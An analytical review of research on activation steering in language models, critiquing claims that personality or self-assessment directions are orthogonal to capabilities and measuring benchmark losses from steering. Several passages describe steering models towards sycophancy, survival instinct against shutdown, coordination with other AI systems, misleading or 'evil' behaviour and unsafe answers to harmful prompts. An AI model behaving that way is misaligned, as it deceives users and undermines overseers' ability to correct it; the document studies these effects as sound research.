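An inner product is a rule of the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. In the ordinary dot product, M is the identity, and the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If M instead has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), both vectors still have length 1, but their inner product, and therefore their cosine, is 0.8, even though neither the vectors nor the network has changed.

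The angles between a language model's token vectors can change without changing its behaviour, which weakens the case for using the dot product to measure them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream can be rotated without affecting behaviour, but rotation preserves angles. Stretching the space does not, and a suitable stretch at the model's output also leaves behaviour unchanged. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a context vector and that token's vector. If we double the first coordinate of every token vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, every score stays the same. But the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* explains that any invertible matrix A can be applied to the token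 vectors without changing the scores, as long as the inverse transpose of A is applied to the context vectors.

A model's output probabilities do not determine the angles between directions inside it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. Angles have no such guarantee. In the terms of *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cosines are meaningful if we treat only rotated copies of a space as the same, but not if we also treat stretched copies as the same. There is some reason to prefer the ordinary dot product inside the network, because the normalisation steps before each layer rescale the residual stream by something close to its ordinary length. But this does not show that unrelated concepts will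 be perpendicular under that dot product.

Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if the output can vary in one while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are causally separable because "king" can change to "queen" (gender), "roi" (language) or "reine" (both). Each concept has a token direction and a context direction. The token direction is the shared difference between token vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". For gender, adding the context direction to the context vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the balance between "king" and "roi".

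Adding a vector to the context changes the score gap between "roi" and "king" by the dot product of that vector with the language difference. A context direction that changes only gender must therefore have a dot product of zero with the token direction for language. This requirement doesn't determine the angle between two token directions. Park and his colleagues determine it by choosing an inner product, defined by a matrix M, that makes the token directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. In practice, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors as M. Multiplying a concept's token direction by M gives its context direction. The inner product therefore connects probing, which uses token directions to read a concept, with steering, which uses context directions to change it.

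The argument is hard to apply to perspective and capability. Its inner product rests on the assumption that separable concepts are perpendicular, so a right angle is not independent evidence about any pair of concepts used to choose M. The argument also concerns concepts that can be changed by swapping one word for another. Skill at arithmetic is not an attribute of the next word, even though a single word can make an answer right or wrong.

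### A claim that personality and reasoning are orthogonal

The evidence does not support Wang's (2025) claim in *The Geometry of Persona* that personality traits occupy directions "largely orthogonal to reasoning vectors", and that one can therefore inject a personality with negligible loss on intelligence benchmarks. If true, this would be almost exactly the separation in question.

Wang trained an encoder on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 24 layers. The encoder takes three sentences picked at random from one character's lines and estimates the character's scores on the "Big Five" personality traits used by psychologists (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Another language model supplied the reference scores, which range from 0 to 1. The abstract describes the base model as frozen, but training updated its last four layers.

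One term in the training objective, ‖WᵀW − I‖², enforces orthogonality between the readouts for the five traits. W holds the readout weights, and the term is smallest when the readouts are perpendicular to one another. The term does not involve reasoning. Wang imposed any resulting orthogonality between traits through training rather than discovering it in the model. The penalty does not apply to the steering vectors, because Wang computed them by subtracting the average neutral embedding from the average embedding of a target character, without using W.

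The first of Wang's three results is a mean squared error of 0.0113 in predicting trait scores, which Wang equates with about 99% accuracy. The typical error is the square root of 0.0113, or about 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1. How good this is depends on how much the characters' scores vary, which Wang does not report. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the encoder explains about 72% of the variance, but if the standard deviation is 0.11, it does barely better than giving every character the average score.

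The second result is a t-SNE plot of 1,000 character embeddings, in which characters with similar openness scores appear near each other. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, but it does not preserve angles. Even if it preserved angles, the plot could not show that personality is separate from reasoning, because it includes no activations from reasoning tasks.

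The third result is a heat map of steering towards a "villain" at different layers and strengths. The best settings, around layers 14 to 16, produced villainous text that stayed coherent, but coherence is a much weaker requirement than skill. Wang gives no benchmark scores to support the claim about benchmarks, and no reasoning vector whose angle with other vectors could be measured. Wang acknowledges that the findings may not hold in much larger models.

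### Angles between traits are a separate matter

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how traits relate to each other. Feng and colleagues used Anthropic's extraction method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find ten vectors, one for each end of the five personality scales. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, but the exceptions are substantial. Opposite ends of a scale, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", have strongly negative cosines, as expected. But "nervous" and "careless" have a positive cosine even though they belong to different scales, which Feng and colleagues attribute to text that also describes anxious people as inattentive.

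Feng and colleagues also tested whether steering one trait moves another. They held the "outgoing" vector at a strength of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, ratings of agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while ratings of extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. On average across five layers, each unit of steering raised agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. The side effect is small but positive at every layer. However, they chose a fairly easy pair, and the result may not hold for pairs such as nervousness and carelessness.

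The angles between traits don't directly show how those traits relate to capabilities. If two traits point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a skill points along (1, 1, 0), the traits are perpendicular to each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the skill. If the traits instead point along (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the skill along (0, 0, 1), the traits overlap heavily, but neither overlaps with the skill. A developer can therefore use the angle between two traits to tell whether she can make a model more outgoing without making it kinder, but not whether the model will still be able to do algebra.

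One steering result suggests that effects can spread beyond the trait scales. Feng and colleagues found that the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of harmful prompts without steering, 29.8% when steered towards "inventive", and 20.5% when steered towards "consistent". Refusing harmful requests is neither a personality trait nor a skill in the sense used here.

On MMLU, a capability test, the full system changed one model's score from 0.71 to 0.70 and another's from 0.66 to 0.67, while a third stayed at 0.64. But the system first predicts how much steering each situation needs, and adds a trait vector only if the predicted strength exceeds 0.5. On MMLU it predicted strengths near zero, so the models answered most questions with little or no steering. The scores therefore provide almost no evidence of how steering would have affected performance.

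The missing angle would not be hard to measure. A researcher could extract a viewpoint subspace and the correctness directions for several skill tests from the same layer of the same model. She could then report the principal angles between them under a stated inner product, with the angles from shuffled labels for comparison.

### Self-assessment and problem solving

Sanyal and colleagues came closer to the question, although they studied the model's forecast of its own success rather than a viewpoint. They used Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. From 3,000 mathematical problems, they selected 423 that a model had solved and 423 that it had not, balanced for topic and matched for length (about 83 tokens on average in both groups). Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted success with 70–75% accuracy, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones.

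They then added the probe's direction to the activation at that token. This raised the probe's estimate of the chance of success, for example from 0.04 to 0.97 on hard maths problems, but did not change accuracy. The reverse intervention, on problems the model normally solves, did not reduce accuracy either.

| Accuracy (%) | Problems usually failed, unsteered | Steered towards "solved" | Problems usually solved, unsteered | Steered towards "unsolved" |
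|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 8.4 | 8.4 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 12.6 | 12.8 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| Coding | 10.9 | 10.8 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Planning | 13.1 | 13.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

The experiment does not establish that the model's self-assessment changed, so it does not show one-way causal separation, in which changing the self-assessment leaves the capability alone. The researchers added the probe's weight vector d to the model's activations, then used the same probe to check the intervention. Adding αd to an activation h raises the dot product h·d by α‖d‖², so a large enough α will push the probe's estimate towards 1 whatever the rest of the model does. A behavioural check would be more convincing, such as asking the steered model whether it expects to solve the problem.

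The statistics also suggest that steering may have done very little. All eight p-values for the change in accuracy lie between 0.91 and 0.99. If steering had no effect and the two runs gave independent answers, the p-values would be spread between 0 and 1, and it would be very unlikely for all eight to exceed 0.9. Such high values make sense if the steered model gave nearly the same answers as before. This would not be surprising, because the intervention was applied to only one token, at one layer, before the model began to write. Finding no change in capability is informative only if the same intervention is shown to change something else in the output.

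Sanyal and colleagues explain the null result geometrically. Activations at the end of the prompt had participation ratios of 33.6 when the model was "confident" and 44.4 when it was not. Activations during the written solution had ratios of 16.0 for successful attempts and 17.9 for failed ones. They conclude that assessment and execution take place in incompatible spaces, so a nudge in the first cannot affect the second.

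The conclusion does not follow, because the number of dimensions in a subspace does not determine where it lies. A one-dimensional line can be perpendicular to a two-dimensional plane or lie within it. Principal angles would distinguish these cases, but the study does not report any. It does report how well each activation fits each subspace, and the better fit switches sharply from one subspace to the other at the first token of the solution. But the researchers built one subspace from prompt tokens and the other from solution tokens, so each would probably fit its own kind of token best even if both served the same computation.

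Sanyal and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two representations arrange the same set of examples. They found values near zero between solved and unsolved problems, and took this as proof that the two are separate geometric objects. But solved and unsolved problems are different examples with no natural pairing. With arbitrary pairs, we should expect a low CKA even if the model represents both groups in exactly the same way.

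### A study in which self-assessment seems to change accuracy

Li and colleagues report the opposite result. They tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, and Llama-4-Scout, using prompts to produce six states. For self-assessed capability, one prompt describes the model as a mathematical expert with years of experience, and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes. This state is therefore much closer to a perspective than Sanyal and colleagues' forecast of success. The other five states are evaluation awareness, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and whether the task calls for a precise answer or open exploration.

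The probe directions for the six states were nearly orthogonal in every model, with a largest absolute cosine of 0.25 and an average below 0.06. Li and colleagues infer that the states are structurally independent. This inference has the same problem with random baselines, and many of the cosines also compare directions from different layers, because each probe came from the layer where it worked best. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the evaluation awareness probe came from layer 6 and the effort probe from layer 4. The probes for the larger models may also have been tested on very little data. Every probe accuracy reported for the 235-billion-parameter model and for Llama-4-Scout is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests test sets of seven examples instead of the 80 that the described method implies.

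A different analysis of the same models gives a very different picture. When Li and colleagues took differences of means instead of probe weights, a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance across the six states. They interpret this component as a general signal that someone has modified the prompt, and argue that the probes pick out separate directions within it. (One state with an unusually long difference vector could produce the same percentages.)

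Probes and differences of means can disagree this much on the same data, even when both are computed correctly. Suppose one state shifts the average activation by (10, 1) and another shifts it by (10, −1), and the variances of the two coordinates are 10 and 1. The two shifts have a cosine of 0.98. For normally distributed activations, the best linear probe divides each coordinate of the shift by its variance, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we instead rescale the coordinates to have equal variance, the cosine between the shifts is 0.82.

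In this example, the orthogonal probes are not even selective. The second probe's reading rises by 11 when the model enters the second state, and by 9 when it enters the first. A researcher could detect this by applying each probe to prompts for the other states. Li and colleagues tested each probe on new questions, but with prompts for the state it was meant to detect.

The steering experiment added or subtracted a vector of length one along the probe direction while the model answered arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Accuracy was 38% without steering, 44% when steering towards high self-assessed capability, and 25% when steering in the opposite direction. The headline increase, from 25% to 44%, compares the two steering directions.

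| Qwen3 model | Questions | Steered towards low capability | Unsteered | Steered towards high capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 200 | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| 14B | 16 | 25% | 38% | 44% |
| 30B | 16 | 88% | 88% | 81% |

The 14-billion-parameter model answered 7 of 16 questions correctly when steered towards high capability, 6 without steering, and 4 when steered the other way. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the difference between 4 and 7 has a p-value of about 0.46. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the change was one question in the opposite direction. That model's unsteered score varied between 13 and 15 out of 16 across the experiments on different states, so a shift of one or two questions is within the usual variation. The test with 200 questions found a difference of three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

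Even if the gain in the 14-billion-parameter model is real, it may not be a gain in skill. A score of 38% on grade-school arithmetic is low for a model that size. Li and colleagues report that a limit of 256 tokens per answer artificially lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's scores in an earlier run, and that they raised the limit to 4,096 for the reported results. They do not mention a higher limit for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose answers averaged about 150 words, compared with about 500 for the larger model. If the short limit still applied, many answers would have stopped before reaching a result. Steering towards high capability reduced hedging and self-correction, which could have helped the model finish within the limit without making it better at arithmetic.

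Li and colleagues also steered along all six directions at once, reasoning that independent directions should each have their intended effect. Five of the six behavioural scores moved the intended way in the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with one in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Across all five models, 16 of the 30 scores moved the intended way, when chance alone would average 15.

The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Neither shows that its intervention worked as intended, and their directions come from different contrasts. One is based on whether the model will solve a given problem, which depends mostly on the problem, and the other on telling the model that it is an expert, which changes the role it plays. Steering the role could affect accuracy even if steering the forecast of success does not, but testing this would take far more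 than 16 questions.

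## What steering a model costs its capabilities

Several studies have tested causal separation directly by steering a model and checking whether its benchmark scores changed. Their results range from almost no loss to accuracy no better than guessing. Much of that variation seems to come from how strongly they steered the model and which tests they used.

### The formula and the dose

As a formula, activation steering at a chosen layer is

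x′ = x + αv,

where x is a token's activation vector, v is the direction and α is a coefficient that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the property.

The coefficient alone does not tell us how strong the intervention is, because directions differ in length and so do residual streams. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering scales below 50 changed behaviour and preserved capabilities, while higher scales cost progressively more. But the 50 is in the units of one method, so it is no guide to anyone using another. The steering dose avoids this problem by comparing the added vector with what is already there:

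dose = |α| ‖v‖ / r,

where r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. If the direction has a norm of 2, the coefficient is 1.5 and the residual stream has a norm of 20, the added vector has length 3 and the dose is 0.15. The same vector added at a layer where the residual norm is 60 gives a dose of only 0.05. Tam's partisan vectors had doses of 0.15 to 0.30.

### Choosing a setting under a capability budget

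Of the studies here, Deepanshu Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* most carefully measures how much capability a model loses when it is steered. Raj steered Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each steering direction is a difference of means over 204 to 900 pairs of answers.

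Raj measured a behaviour by giving the model questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The score is the probability the model assigns to that answer, rescaled so that the two probabilities sum to 1 and averaged over questions. The gain from steering is how far it moves this score in the intended direction.

Raj first chose which layer to steer. Raj scanned every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1 to find the region where steering changed the behaviour most, then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at nine layers around it and kept the layer with the largest combined gains in both directions. The chosen layers were between about 35% and 52% of the way through the three 32-layer models, and between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Raj did not use benchmark scores to choose the layer, so steering at another layer might have changed the behaviour nearly as much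 while lowering those scores less.

Raj then chose the coefficient, this time taking capability into account. A capability budget is the largest loss that an intervention may cause on any of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a scene). Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. For each budget, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest gain among those that stayed within it on all three benchmarks. If none qualified, Raj set the coefficient to zero, which leaves the model unsteered.

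Raj then froze the settings, tested both behaviour and capability on new questions, and did not retune any setting that failed. Without this step, the results would be too optimistic, because whichever of several coefficients scores best on one set of questions does so partly by luck.

### Why noise can fail a setting

A setting passed only if the lower confidence bound on its change in accuracy was within the budget. Raj found this bound by resampling the benchmark questions 10,000 times, recalculating the change each time, and using the spread of the results. For example, if a setting loses 0.5 points on MMLU but its bound allows for a loss of up to 1.8 points, it fails the 1-point budget and passes the 3-point one.

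Raj's rule requires evidence that steering is harmless, so testing fewer questions makes it harder for a setting to pass. A test for a statistically significant loss, by contrast, can find none simply because it uses too few questions.

The drawback is that harmless settings can fail a tight budget. Suppose a benchmark has 1,500 questions and steering changes whether the model gets them right in 4% of cases, with as many gains as losses. The standard error of the change is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, so the lower bound will be about 1 point below the observed change. This setting would fail the 1-point budget about half the time despite doing no net harm. If the same were true of all three benchmarks, and their results were independent, the setting would pass all three about one time in eight. It would almost never fail the 3-point budget.

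### How many settings held up

There are 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Passed both behaviour and capability tests | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

When the limit on capability loss was 1 point, that loss was the main obstacle to steering. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only nine stayed within the limit. Counting the 32 combinations where Raj found no acceptable coefficient, steering succeeded in 16% of cases.

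Steering did not necessarily damage the models in the other 84%. Some settings probably passed the first capability test by luck and failed the second without it, and Raj acknowledges that the confidence bounds may explain part of the low survival rate at 1 point. The 3-point result is more informative, but a setting with a true loss of 1.5 points would usually pass, so survival at this budget means that the loss is small but not necessarily zero.

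Results also varied by model. At 3 points, 12 of 14 settings survived in Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 in Mistral. At 1 point, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 nonzero settings surviving, while all 3 of Llama 2's failed.

### Matched control directions

Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the mean gain on new questions was 0.124, equivalent to raising the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.50 to about 0.62. To check that the direction of the push mattered, and not just its size, Raj compared each setting with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind.

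The simplest control was a random vector of the same length. Another used the original pairs of answers but randomly swapped which answer was labelled as showing the behaviour, which kept the extraction procedure the same but removed the meaning of the labels. For the most demanding control, Raj scaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions).

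All three kinds of control vector had mean gains near zero. The real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of random vectors in 105 of 109 settings, of disruption-matched vectors in 92, and of shuffled-label vectors in 79. Shuffled-label vectors are probably harder to beat because they come from differences between real activations, so they tend to lie in the relatively few dimensions along which activations vary most.

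These controls show that the change in behaviour depends on the direction, but to judge separability we would also need to know whether the loss of capability does. If a random vector of the same length lowers MMLU scores as much as the sycophancy vector, the loss comes from disturbing the network in general and is not evidence that sycophancy and knowledge are linked. Raj gives no benchmark scores for the control directions.

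### Losses on tests without protection

Raj also ran the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two tests that weren't used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

The GSM8K result is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions. The loss was statistically distinguishable from zero in just 14 of the 56 conditions, but the other 42 are not evidence that steering is harmless. If steering changes whether the model is right on a fifth of the questions, a 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, so a single condition would often fail to detect a true loss of 10 points. The average across conditions is more reliable, but every condition used the same 64 questions. If those questions were unusually easy to disrupt, every estimate of the loss would be too high.

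If the loss is real, the length of the answers may help explain it. A multiple-choice question asks for one decision, whereas a word problem takes a chain of correct steps, and the steering vector is present at every token the model writes. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, so that it solves 85% of problems. If steering lowers the success rate per step by 1.5 points, to 96.5%, the model will solve only 75% of problems, a drop of about 10 points.

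Damage also increased with the dose, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the worsening of Wikipedia predictions and 0.57 for the GSM8K loss. The dose doesn't reflect which behaviour the vector represents, so the first correlation in particular suggests that much of the damage is general disruption.

When Raj steered Llama 3.1, the model also sometimes did not end its free-form responses, a failure that multiple-choice tests cannot detect. It was still writing at 4,096 tokens in 7 of 24 responses when steered away from refusal, and in 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination.

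The intended behaviour did not always carry over to free-form answers either. Another language model, not told which answers were steered, rated them from 0 to 4. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. For these two behaviours, a developer could lose some of the model's capability without getting the change she wanted.

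### Cosines and side effects

Raj also tested whether the angle between two behaviour directions predicts how steering one behaviour changes the other. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours at a dose of 0.20 and measured the change in each of the other six, at seven depths in four models, which gave 1,176 measurements of transfer.

The rank correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.290 when both kept their signs. This relationship is weak but unlikely to be chance. The labels of seven behaviours can be assigned in 5,040 ways, and the reported p-value of 0.000198 is one in 5,040, so the true assignment gave a stronger correlation than any other. When Raj ignored the signs and tested whether larger overlaps go with larger side effects, the correlation was only 0.042.

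A positive cosine is some evidence that steering one behaviour up will push the other up too, but the size of the cosine barely predicts by how much. Depth mattered more, with an average side effect of 0.036 about 42% of the way through the models and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. A small cosine between a perspective and a skill would therefore be only weak evidence that steering the perspective leaves the skill intact, although the experiment compared behaviours only with each other and not with any benchmark skill.

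### A steering tool with much larger losses

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) report far greater damage to capabilities in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a desired behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes the values of those features.

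The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B toward 14 behaviours, including being humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading. The models reasoned in writing through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Condition | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: MMLU | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: MMLU |
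|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt asks for the behaviour | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. In the 8B model, steering towards "concise", "diplomatic" or "persuasive" left accuracy at about 61%. Steering towards "humorous" reduced it to 32.2%, and steering towards "educational" reduced it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing.

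Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the way Auto Steer changes activations, not from the behaviours themselves, because prompting for the same behaviours did no damage. This comparison is weak in the 70B model, where prompting barely changed the behaviour (3.09 to 3.11) and so would not be expected to do much damage. The 8B results support their conclusion better. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone and did less damage, so accuracy does not fall by a fixed amount for each increase in the behaviour.

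The accuracy figures don't distinguish lost knowledge from failure to finish the task. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it lacked an answer in the required format, and incoherent responses often lacked one.

They also tested only the tool's default strength, so the results do not show whether a lower one would have kept most of the behaviour with less loss of capability. This partly explains the contrast with Raj, who looked for coefficients that preserved benchmark scores.

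*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* explains a similar result differently. Amplifying features linked to refusal lowered scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs unrelated to refusal, which the paper takes as a sign that refusal may be entangled with general capability. However, Duan (2026) notes in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* that sparse-autoencoder steering can disturb features unrelated to its target, so it could cause such losses even if refusal has no special link to capability. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amounts would help to tell the two explanations apart.

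### Side effects across five methods

The most favourable evidence for separation comes from *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025). They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, aiming to increase harmful answers, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. Three of the methods add a vector, and two mainly remove the activation's component along a direction. Each time, the researchers measured the effects on 17 datasets in seven categories. (They call these categories "perspectives", but they mean areas of safety such as bias, not viewpoints.)

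Entanglement, the measure of side effects, is the root-mean-square change in scores on the datasets outside the target category, so opposite changes do not cancel out. If three scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 4.9.

Entanglement stayed below 2% on the reasoning tests, ARC-Challenge and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), whichever behaviour was steered. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and normative judgment, which includes political views, changed most. Entanglement in the most affected category exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models.

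In the political test, models chose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's choices to the left and Llama's to the right. The shifts were especially large when the researchers turned off a safeguard described below. An intervention aimed at made-up facts can therefore also change a model's political viewpoint.

On its face, this is a pattern in which political answers move and reasoning does not. But there are several reasons why the reasoning scores might have stayed still:

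- The standard procedure discarded settings that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, overall entanglement often more than doubled.
- The averages include interventions that hardly worked. One of the vector-adding methods, for example, had almost no effect on harmfulness in Gemma, and an intervention that does nothing will spare reasoning.
- Models of this size usually score not far above chance on GPQA, so their scores have little room to fall.

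For hallucination, the side effects of steering usually outweighed the benefits. Siu and colleagues divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement, and the ratio exceeded 1 in only 2 of 15 combinations of method and model. For harmfulness, the two removal methods did much better, with ratios from 4.5 to 9.4.

They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt resembles the intended kind. For harmfulness, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and had far fewer side effects. That is useful to a developer, but like Feng and colleagues' MMLU scores, it is weak evidence about whether perspective can be separated from capabilities, because the model may not be steered during the reasoning tests. For bias prompts, which resemble ordinary instructions, steering switched on too often and the advantage disappeared.

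### How the length of the vector contributes to damage

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If the activation starts out perpendicular to the steering direction, a dose of 0.15 turns it by 8.5 degrees and lengthens it by about 1%, while a dose of 1 turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, examined the effects of direction and length separately in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes for truthfulness, toxicity and positive sentiment worked about as well when the researchers rescaled every activation to length one, but were close to chance when given only the length. On movie-review sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy was 92.5% with the full activation, 92.4% with the direction alone and 53.4% with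 the length alone. These properties are therefore encoded in the direction of the activation.

The researchers rotated every token's activation until it had a chosen cosine with the steering direction, then either kept the activation's original length or multiplied that length by a fixed factor. The length affected how well the steered models worked.

| Target cosine | Equivalent dose | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Gain on steered property, length kept |
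|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | × 1.10 | × 1.12 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | × 1.71 | × 1.69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | × 7.98 | × 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | × 151.8 | × 83.5 | 3.5 points |

(The equivalent dose is the amount of ordinary steering that would produce the same cosine, again starting from perpendicular.)

Steering achieved nearly all its benefit by a cosine of 0.3. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than a point and multiplied perplexity almost fivefold, and at 0.7 the benefit shrank. Allowing the activation to grow by 20% nearly halved perplexity at the strongest setting, but it was still 83.5 times its usual level, which makes the model useless. Most of the damage came from changing the activation's angle, though its length also affected how severe the damage was.

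Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can carry. If the length is fixed, strengthening the steered property leaves less room for everything else. When the cosine between the activation and the steering direction is 0.7, the part of the activation perpendicular to that direction shrinks to 71% of the activation's original length, or to 86% if the whole activation is made 20% longer. Simply adding a steering vector to the activation does not shrink the perpendicular part.

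Alternatively, a longer activation might reduce damage by limiting the influence of later layers that are working from distorted input. These layers normalise the activation before using it, so they should produce much the same output when it is longer. But each layer adds its output to the stream, and that output has less effect when the stream is already long. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

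The length of an activation also seems to matter less for ordinary steering. When the researchers added the same vector to every token and then restored each activation's original length, perplexity and the steered property were nearly the same as with addition alone. Correcting the length is therefore unlikely to remove the capability losses that Raj measured.

A further test held the activation's length and its cosine with the steering direction fixed and turned the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by a further 22–23% and MMLU fell by just over a point. Random turns raised perplexity by 15–21%, and turns along the directions in which activations vary most raised it by 32–43%. This is evidence that disturbing an activation can harm a model even when the target property stays the same.

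### What a loss can and cannot establish

When steering lowers a benchmark score, it shows that a particular vector, applied at a particular layer and strength, affected performance on that test. This is evidence that the intervention didn't separate the trait from the skill, but it doesn't show that the two depend on the same parts of the model. A strong push in an arbitrary direction can also hurt performance, and a model steered to hallucinate *should* get more facts wrong, much as a model playing Darwin should.

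Raj's 40 surviving settings changed the model's behaviour, and the tests were sensitive enough to rule out a loss of more than 3 points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The GSM8K results are a reason not to extend this conclusion to other skills.

The behaviours in these studies are mostly traits and dispositions. Survival instinct and corrigibility come closer to viewpoints, since they are tested with questions about the model's stance on being shut down or corrected. Part of Raj's sycophancy dataset concerns politics, but the direction represents agreement with the user, not a political view. Siu and colleagues measured political views only as a side effect of steering something else. Kim and colleagues steered political viewpoints, as did Tam, but neither ran benchmark tests, so the effect of changing a model's politics this way on its capabilities is still unmeasured.

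## Whether more precise interventions reduce the cost

Some of the capability loss from steering may occur because adding one vector to every token is a crude way to change a trait, rather than because the trait and the skill are linked. Researchers can test this by checking whether a more precise way of changing the trait reduces the loss. Suppose two methods raise a model's sycophancy by the same amount, but one lowers its benchmark score by 6 points and the other by 1. At least 5 of the 6 points lost with the first method are then due to the method itself. The remaining point could come from sycophancy or from imprecision in the second method.

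This argument can only lower an estimate of how entangled a trait and a skill are, because a method that harms the skill less may exist even if nobody finds it.

The argument also requires the two methods to have the same effect. Stronger steering tends to increase losses faster than benefits, as it did with Aparin and Gaintseva's rotations, so any method with a weaker effect will look more precise. Suppose a vector raises sycophancy by 20 points and lowers capability by 6, but at a lower strength raises sycophancy by 10 and lowers capability by 1. A new method that gets the same results as the weaker setting is no better than the old vector.

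### Steering during training

Anthropic's persona vectors come from an automated pipeline that needs only a trait's name and description. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The pipeline generates 200 responses by combining 20 questions likely to bring out the trait with five pairs of system prompts, where one prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. It then averages the activations over all the tokens of each response and applies contrastive extraction to the encouraged and discouraged responses.

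Anthropic then fine-tuned models on data that gave them bad traits. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for example, made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting a trait's vector whenever the fine-tuned model was in use reduced the trait but also lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards limited the trait with "little-to-no degradation" on MMLU.

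Pushing a model towards evil during training can make it less evil afterwards. Anthropic's explanation is that the training data rewards the answers an evil model would give. If the vector already supplies the evil, training changes the weights less in that direction, and removing the vector then removes the trait.

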